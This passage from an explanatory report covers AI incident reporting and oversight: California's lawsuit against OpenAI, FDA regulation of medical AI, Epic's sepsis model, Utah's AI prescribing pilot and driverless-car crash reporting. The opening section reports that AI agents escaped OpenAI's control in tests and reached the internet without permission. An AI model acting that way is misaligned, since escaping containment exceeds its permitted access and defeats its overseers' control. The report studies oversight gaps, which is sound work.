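California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had stronger tools than the Office of Emergency Services. His office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Xinhua reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. Neither law requires the state to prove that a "critical safety incident" took place.

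According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, although it had made only 27 of these cases public. The state also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own timeline gives that argument some support, since staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May and had investigated two alerts before the attack. OpenAI could answer that it took the July alert seriously, shut down the system involved and added new restrictions before resuming testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

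OpenAI replied that the state appears to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A spokesperson added that the company had published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards. Other developers have disclosed similar escapes, so OpenAI has a fair point about whom the state chose to sue, but its reply does not address the claim that it disclosed only a third of its incidents.

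The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They would be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

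The European Commission has also made its own inquiries, and fifteen US states have jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The lawsuit could discourage other companies from disclosing as much as OpenAI did, because the state can now use OpenAI's detailed published account against it. Mandatory reporting would weaken the incentive to publish less, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

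### Incident reports and public databases

Beyond this case, information about AI failures comes from legal reports to authorities and from public databases, some of which are maintained by volunteers and researchers. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from the public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news reports. Sidhu and colleagues compared how these sources define an incident. The definitions differ most on whether an event that caused no harm counts.

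| Source | What counts | Includes events without actual harm? | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | No | Authorities |
| SB 53 | The four categories of critical safety incident | Only some cases of deception | State officials |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Yes | Anyone |
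| AIAAIC Repository | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Yes | Anyone |
| OECD monitor | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, rights violations, harm to property or the environment | No | Anyone |

In 2025 the OECD published a common format for incident reports, meant as a benchmark across countries and industries. A shared format makes reports easier to compare, but countries do not have to adopt the OECD's, and the EU and California have written their own definitions into law.

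Counts from these sources cannot be read as rates, because they do not include how often people used each system. If one chatbot has 100 recorded incidents in a billion conversations and another has 10 in ten million, the second has fewer incidents but is ten times as likely to cause one in any given conversation. The counts also depend on what journalists cover and what people choose to submit. The AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a leaderboard of contributors, so its total can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. Even a complete list would need a rule for repeated failures, because there is no agreement on whether the same fault in a thousand deployments is one incident or a thousand.

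If California's figures are right, OpenAI's public statements did not cover about two-thirds of the incidents. Automated monitoring also misses cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

The paper describes the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap. Companies have no shared scale for severity, and existing ways of storing records of what AI agents do may not let an investigator reconstruct how several agents acted together. The paper offers monitoring guidelines and a report template to help fill these gaps.

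AI also has no widely used system for reporting near misses, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. The events at OpenAI in May and June were near misses. If other developers had heard about them in June, they could have checked their own test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. In a November review of 24 countries, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review used public information up to the end of August, so it may have missed confidential arrangements between companies and governments.

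## AI in medicine after approval

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AI developers mostly have no such duty, but the requirement does cover the many AI products that count as medical devices. Congress designed the system for faults that a nurse notices at once, such as a pump that stops working, and it is much harder to notice when software slowly becomes less accurate.

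### How the FDA sorts devices

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Class I holds simple products such as tongue depressors, most of which can go on sale without review. Class II carries moderate risk and includes most AI devices. Class III is for devices that sustain life or could do serious harm if they failed, such as pacemakers. An FDA bulletin names three routes to market for AI devices:

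| Route | Used for | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A device similar to one already on sale | It is about as safe and effective as the earlier device |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus special ones for that kind of device, are enough to keep it safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that it is safe and effective |

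Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). This route is the fastest for software that resembles an existing product, and it often requires no trial in patients. The existing product may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older one, so a new device can be several steps removed from any clinical evidence.

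The FDA's public *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and 76 percent were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The true number of devices is higher because the FDA's list, which the agency does not describe as comprehensive, leaves out newly authorised devices until the agency has published summaries of its decisions.

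Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a medical device, and so does not need FDA review, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information about the patient, it must make recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. A program that warns of a drug interaction and cites the guideline can qualify, but one that reads X-rays cannot. The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because a doctor may see the inputs to a complex model but be unable to judge how it weighed them.

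The rules are also unclear for software that a hospital builds for its own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating these systems as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

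Generative AI fits the existing categories poorly, since one product might answer a patient's question, summarise a record and order a test. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, which proposes judging their risk on two scales. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, describes these in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) as how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports the approach but wants refinements. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the FDA has not yet turned it into rules.

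### Why accuracy changes after release

A model learns patterns from the patients, equipment and medical practice in its training data. Its accuracy can fall when any of these changes, a problem engineers call drift. For example, a hospital might replace its scanners, open a cancer ward or start ordering a blood test earlier in a patient's stay. The software stays the same and gives no sign that it has become less accurate.

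A change in how common a disease is can cause problems even if the software recognises it as well as before. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. Suppose a program's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
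| Patients with the disease | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Sick patients flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms for each correct one | 1 | 11 |

A company could truthfully advertise the same sensitivity and specificity to hospitals A and B, even though half the alarms are correct at hospital A and only about one in twelve at hospital B. Staff at hospital B may well start ignoring their alarms.

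Drift can also be sudden. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that predicted sepsis because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had set off many false alerts (Finlayson et al., *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

Drift is harder to measure because doctors act on the model's warnings. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. A hospital that relied on those records alone might remove a model that was saving lives.

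### Reports, recalls and change plans

The FDA has three main tools for overseeing devices already in use. The first is the adverse event report. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they do not have to report malfunctions.

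These reports are weak evidence of how accurate the software is. When software misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and perhaps nobody will connect the later diagnosis with the software. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices, and nearly all the reports concerned fewer than five products. The other devices probably made more harmful errors than were reported.

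A recall removes or corrects a faulty device. The manufacturer usually starts it, and for software it often means installing an update. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 AI devices in which 5.8 percent were eventually recalled, mostly for software problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found a similar share, 60 of 950 devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical testing had more recalls. A low recall rate, like a low count of incident reports, may only mean that few people are looking for problems.

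The third tool is the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA agree to future updates when it authorises a device. Without one, a company may need to make a new submission before it significantly retrains its model. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test each one, and the risks. A company selling software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it each year with images from new scanners, and to release an update only if sensitivity stays above 92 percent on a fixed set of test images.

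Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The plans let a company make updates the FDA has agreed to in advance without a new submission, which removes one reason to leave an outdated model in place. But they don't require the company to look for drift, and the company runs the tests itself.

### How much evidence there is

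Few AI devices have published evidence that they help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and medical journals for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been tested for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The review of 691 devices that IntuitionLabs cites found similarly little evidence in the FDA's summaries, of which 1.6 percent cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1 percent reported patient outcomes.

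The lowest figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Software that removes noise from a scan could be useful without measurably reducing deaths, and a search may miss studies that call a product by another name. Using a more generous count, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) still found no published evidence for 64 of 100 commercial AI products for radiology in Europe. Most of the evidence for the other 36 concerned accuracy rather than patients' health. Lunde blames the lack of evidence on the reliance on comparison with earlier devices, the cost of trials across many hospitals, and weak financial incentives. Companies that can sell a product without a trial have little reason to pay for one, especially when the results might be unfavorable.

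The FDA has been looking for ways to gather evidence on AI devices after their release. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that encouraged companies to include monitoring plans in their applications. That September it asked the public how to measure the devices' performance in real use, including what should trigger a closer look and who should do the measuring. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

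In November 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part but has given no timetable or contract value. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and the first have arrived. The FDA can order a study after release for some individual devices, but it has no general requirement for regular accuracy checks like the monitoring plans in the EU's AI Act.

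### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known test of a clinical model after its release was a university hospital's study of a sepsis model from Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early antibiotics can save the patient's life. Epic's model repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the health record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without an FDA review or any published independent test comparable in size to the university hospital's.

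*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The sample covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7 percent.

The researchers measured the model's area under the curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

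They then looked at what would have happened if the hospital had sent an alert whenever the score reached 6, which was within the range Epic recommended:

- The model would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67 percent.
- It would have sent alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total.
- Only 843 of those alerts, or 12 percent, would have been for patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one.
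- It would have picked out 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

The last figure matters most in judging whether the model was useful, because doctors gain nothing from a warning about a patient they are already treating. Those 183 patients were 7 percent of the sepsis cases, and finding them would have meant 6,128 false alarms.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose partly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model partly on billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

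Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair objection to the alert figures, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more missed cases. But the area under the curve takes every possible threshold into account, so a hospital would have had to retrain the model, not just adjust the threshold, to raise it from 0.63.

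Epic changed the model in 2022, the health news site STAT reported that October. The company began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. A university study had helped to expose the faults, and no regulator had ordered the changes.

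Later studies of the original version had mixed results. Lyons and colleagues (2023) examined it in nine hospitals in one network and found areas under the curve from 0.55 to 0.73. It did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses besides sepsis. This supports testing in each hospital, because an average for the network would have misled some of its hospitals.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, studied about 77,000 hospital stays to find out whether the model gave doctors new information. Its accuracy was 87 percent for predictions from the whole stay, but 62 percent for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53 percent, barely better than guessing, for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model's predictions had largely been based on signs in the record that doctors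 already suspected sepsis.

Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found a benefit in a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland, where the model's alerts went to doctors and a pharmacist for about half of 598 patients. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A model that ranks patients poorly can still help if someone is responsible for responding, though the trial covered only one department and the pharmacist may account for much of the improvement.

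### What hospitals can check

Hospitals have the records needed to compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients. A hospital can first run a new model for a few months without showing its predictions to staff, then compare those predictions with the eventual diagnoses. It can then set the alert threshold so that its nurses have time to respond to the alerts, and repeat the comparison after any major change in equipment or patients.

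Many US hospitals that use predictive models do not test them on their own data. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*. About 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested at least some of them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these tests. Poorer hospitals are therefore more likely to use models that nobody has checked on their patients, who may differ most from those in the training data.

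A hospital also needs to decide who can switch a model off before it introduces the tool, as Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's president, told a conference in November. Health Data Management adds that someone must be able to override a single output, suspend the software across a unit, and decide when it is safe to use again. Schabacker also doubted that having a clinician glance at each X-ray gives much protection. A hospital that relies on such a review should measure how often the review catches serious errors, for instance by asking a second radiologist to re-read a sample without seeing the software's result.

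### The dispute over assurance laboratories

Some experts think a shared testing service would help hospitals that cannot test AI models themselves. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), founded in 2021, brings together health systems such as Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford with technology companies including Microsoft and Google. In a December 2023 *JAMA* article, several of its leaders proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories, with co-authors including an FDA official and the head of the federal office for health information technology. The laboratories would test models on data from many hospitals and publish the results. They could also help hospitals monitor models after installation.

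Testing an AI system once and sharing the results would cost much less than having thousands of hospitals repeat the tests. A laboratory with records from several regions could also find out whether the system works poorly for groups of patients who are too few in any one hospital to study.

Opponents mainly object to who would run the laboratories. Large academic hospitals develop and sell AI themselves, so a start-up might have to pay a competitor to judge its product. The laboratories would also have the usual auditor's conflict of interest, because their customers would be the companies they examine. In 2024 Republican members of Congress asked the FDA about conflicts of interest in the plan, and the two federal officials who were non-voting members of the coalition's board stepped down. Politico reported in October 2025 that Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, opposed giving the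 coalition a quasi-regulatory role and feared that it would favour large incumbents.

A further objection is scientific. Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that good results elsewhere cannot establish that a model works in a particular hospital, and that hospitals should instead test repeatedly on their own data. The nine-hospital study of Epic's model supports their argument. But a national laboratory could have found that the model performed poorly in most places, so that hospitals did not each have to buy it to find out. A hospital can therefore use central tests to decide whether to buy a model, then test it locally to decide whether to keep using it.

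The coalition has since moved towards guidance. It publishes a standard form for developers to describe a model's training data, performance and limits. In September 2025, the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals take the Joint Commission seriously because Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, accepts its accreditation.

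### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing an arrangement in which doctors check fewer of an AI system's decisions as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The software can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne.

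Utah set up the pilot by contract. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the office can suspend certain state rules for a company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. For this pilot, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm the software causes. The agreement also states that the arrangement is not an endorsement.

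Federal law still applies to Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, and the state cannot waive FDA review if that law requires it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began.

Physician review loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out from the company's own description:

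| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology reports one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would end it at about the 600th patient instead of the 500th. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks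 and the second at least eight.

Nolla's physicians produce most of the evidence. Zaid Fadul, who helps oversee the pilot, is also the company's chief medical adviser. The state gets monthly reports on patient numbers, outcomes and other matters. The agreement also lets Nolla share data with outside auditors vetted by the state, after removing names and other identifying details from individual records. Auditors who re-examined cases would be a stronger check than the monthly reports.

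Utah had already met opposition to a pilot in which software from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 percent after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it and that each renewal requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms that eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complained that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

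The incidents reported in the Doctronic pilot posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The state brought in members of the medical board before the acne pilot, KSL reports. Acne treatments are also a safer place to start than drugs for chronic illness, because they are mild and patients can see whether they work.

### What the samples can detect

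The first 100 patients can reveal only fairly common errors. If physicians find no serious error in *n* prescriptions, the highest plausible error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3 divided by *n*. That is 3 percent for 100 patients and 0.6 percent for 500. If the software made a serious error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, physicians would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing one among the first 100 patients and a 39 percent chance among the first 500.

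The 95 percent agreement target has a similar weakness. If physicians would disagree with the software in 8 percent of cases in the long run, it would still have about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements in the first 100 cases. As further evidence, Nolla reports testing more than 10,000 cases beforehand and more than 96 percent agreement from clinicians in real cases. But agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a physician who sees the software's recommendation first may go along with it, and some disagreements are harmless differences of preference, such as between two creams. The two independent reviews in the first stage could help, because they allow the state to compare how often physicians disagree with the software and how often they disagree with each other.

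Results for particular groups will be even less certain. Skin conditions look different on dark skin, for example, and if ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, no errors among those ten would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent for that group.

Suppose that in the third stage Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten contain a serious error. A random 10 percent sample would on average include one of the ten, and in about a third of months it would include none. The rule that a physician reviews every side effect helps find some of the errors the sample misses, since a patient with a painful rash is likely to complain. It doesn't help with errors that patients cannot recognise, such as the software treating a skin cancer as a pimple.

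Utah could instead choose the error rate it is willing to accept and use it to calculate how many prescriptions physicians should review. To be 95 percent confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 prescriptions, physicians would have to review about 3,000 and find no serious errors. That is six times as many as the first 500 patients would provide if each received one prescription.

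## Crash reporting for driverless cars

Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Researchers have learned more from these reports than from adverse event reports on medical AI or public databases of AI incidents, because a crash is easier to notice than a missed diagnosis and a driverless car's sensors record it. But companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many miles their cars drive, a number needed to calculate a crash rate.

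### What companies must report

NHTSA imposes the requirement through a standing general order, which applied to 106 named companies in 2026, including carmakers, software developers and operators of driverless taxis. The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, like the one in the driverless taxis of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

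A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, sets these deadlines:

| Crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
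| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears through a news story or a complaint it has not checked. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

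NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, without personal information. Companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders can often learn how a crash happened only from the written account. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether each request is justified, and the agency withholds the information in the meantime.

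The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several rules. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. They also had to report every crash of an automated car, however minor, and Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA argued that it often took several days to follow up anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly about noteworthy crashes. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report.

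In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the reporting requirement for three years. It received 14, most of them in favour, and kept the rules unchanged. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies will spend about $2.4 million a year on staff time to file about 9,600 reports, and the agency will spend about $700,000 on screening them. The combined cost is roughly $325 per report.

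### Who does what

Companies hold the sensor recordings, the software and the mileage records. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, collects the crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order a recall, though companies usually start one before it does. NHTSA does not approve driverless cars before they go on the road.

States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deploying the cars, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits for carrying passengers. A 2025 Texas law requires driverless operators to get state authorisation. A state can therefore stop a service quickly by suspending its permit, while a federal defect investigation can take months.

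Researchers and insurers use the reports and mileage data to calculate crash rates, which they compare with those of human drivers. They depend on the companies for much of the data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the companies to report crashes, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

### Why a count is not a rate

A count of crashes, like a count of chatbot incidents, means little without a measure of use. Suppose a driverless fleet drives 50 million miles in a year and has 60 crashes, or 1.2 per million miles. If human drivers in the same area have 4 per million miles, the fleet's crash rate is 70 percent lower.

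Even with the mileage, the answer depends on which crashes and roads the researcher compares. Suppose the fleet reported 280 crashes, of which 60 were serious enough for a person to call the police and 12 caused injuries. Suppose too that people report only half their crashes to the police.

| Comparison | Fleet, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | The fleet's rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
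| All its crashes against human crashes known to police | 5.6 | 4.0 | 40% higher |
| All its crashes against all human crashes | 5.6 | 8.0 | 30% lower |
| Serious enough for the police, on the same kinds of road | 1.2 | 4.0 | 70% lower |
| The same, but the human figure includes freeways that the fleet avoids | 1.2 | 3.0 | 60% lower |
| Injury crashes only | 0.24 | 1.5 | 84% lower |

A driverless fleet can look worse than it is because companies report scrapes that most drivers would not. Including freeways in the human crash rate has the same effect, since people crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets. Comparing only crashes that cause injuries avoids many of the problems with minor crashes, but it leaves fewer crashes to count, which makes the result less certain.

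### Studies of Waymo's crash rate

Most of the leading studies concern Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage and other US operators publish little or none. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared the company's crash reports with police data on human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo staff. Waymo also keeps a public page of its latest results.

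The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. It uses crash reports from NHTSA and mileage from Waymo.

| Study | Driverless miles | Compared with | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 55% lower for police-reported crashes, 80% lower for injury crashes |
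| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers from the same postal areas | 88% lower for property damage claims, 92% lower for injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60–75%) |
| Waymo's page, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% lower for injury crashes (about 79–85%), 95% lower for serious injuries or deaths (about 85–99%) |

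The intervals in the last row are based on Waymo's crash counts and assume the human rate is exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had only about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58.

The IIHS researchers had to do a lot of work to make the reports comparable. They reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not on public roads, were not crashes or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. That gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

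Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The study also could not establish whether Waymo is safer around cyclists, because it had only three crashes involving them.

The human baseline also makes a large difference. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo comes out safer with either rate. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, but correcting for that raises 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is reasonable, since dense districts have more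 crashes, but outsiders can't check it without detailed data on its routes.

Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with driving, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no one inside to be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an independent study of all companies' reports, found injuries in 28 percent of the more severe driverless crashes and 66 percent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the difference.

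The absence of deaths in the IIHS sample is weak evidence too. At the study's human rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. The IIHS study and Waymo's page also leave out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so its record may not carry over to new places.

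All these studies rely on Waymo for mileage, and those based on crash reports rely on companies' descriptions of what happened. Jang found that in at least 18 percent of crashes in which an airbag inflated, the written account did not mention the airbag. The claims study is a useful check because people outside Waymo file the claims. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious recent crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel, not its driving software.

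Waymo's results do not apply to its competitors. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) used mileage reported to California regulators to compare services in San Francisco. Human Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's driverless pilot had 14.1, but Waymo had driven under a million miles, so the difference could easily be chance. The driverless cars of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had about 60 crashes per million miles.

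### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting regulators, but they did not mention it. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the staff meant to rely on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the standing order also left out the dragging.

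California's DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The DMV obtained a full copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash.

The following year, Cruise settled with the California Public Utilities Commission for $112,500 and with NHTSA for $1.5 million. It also admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums were very small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

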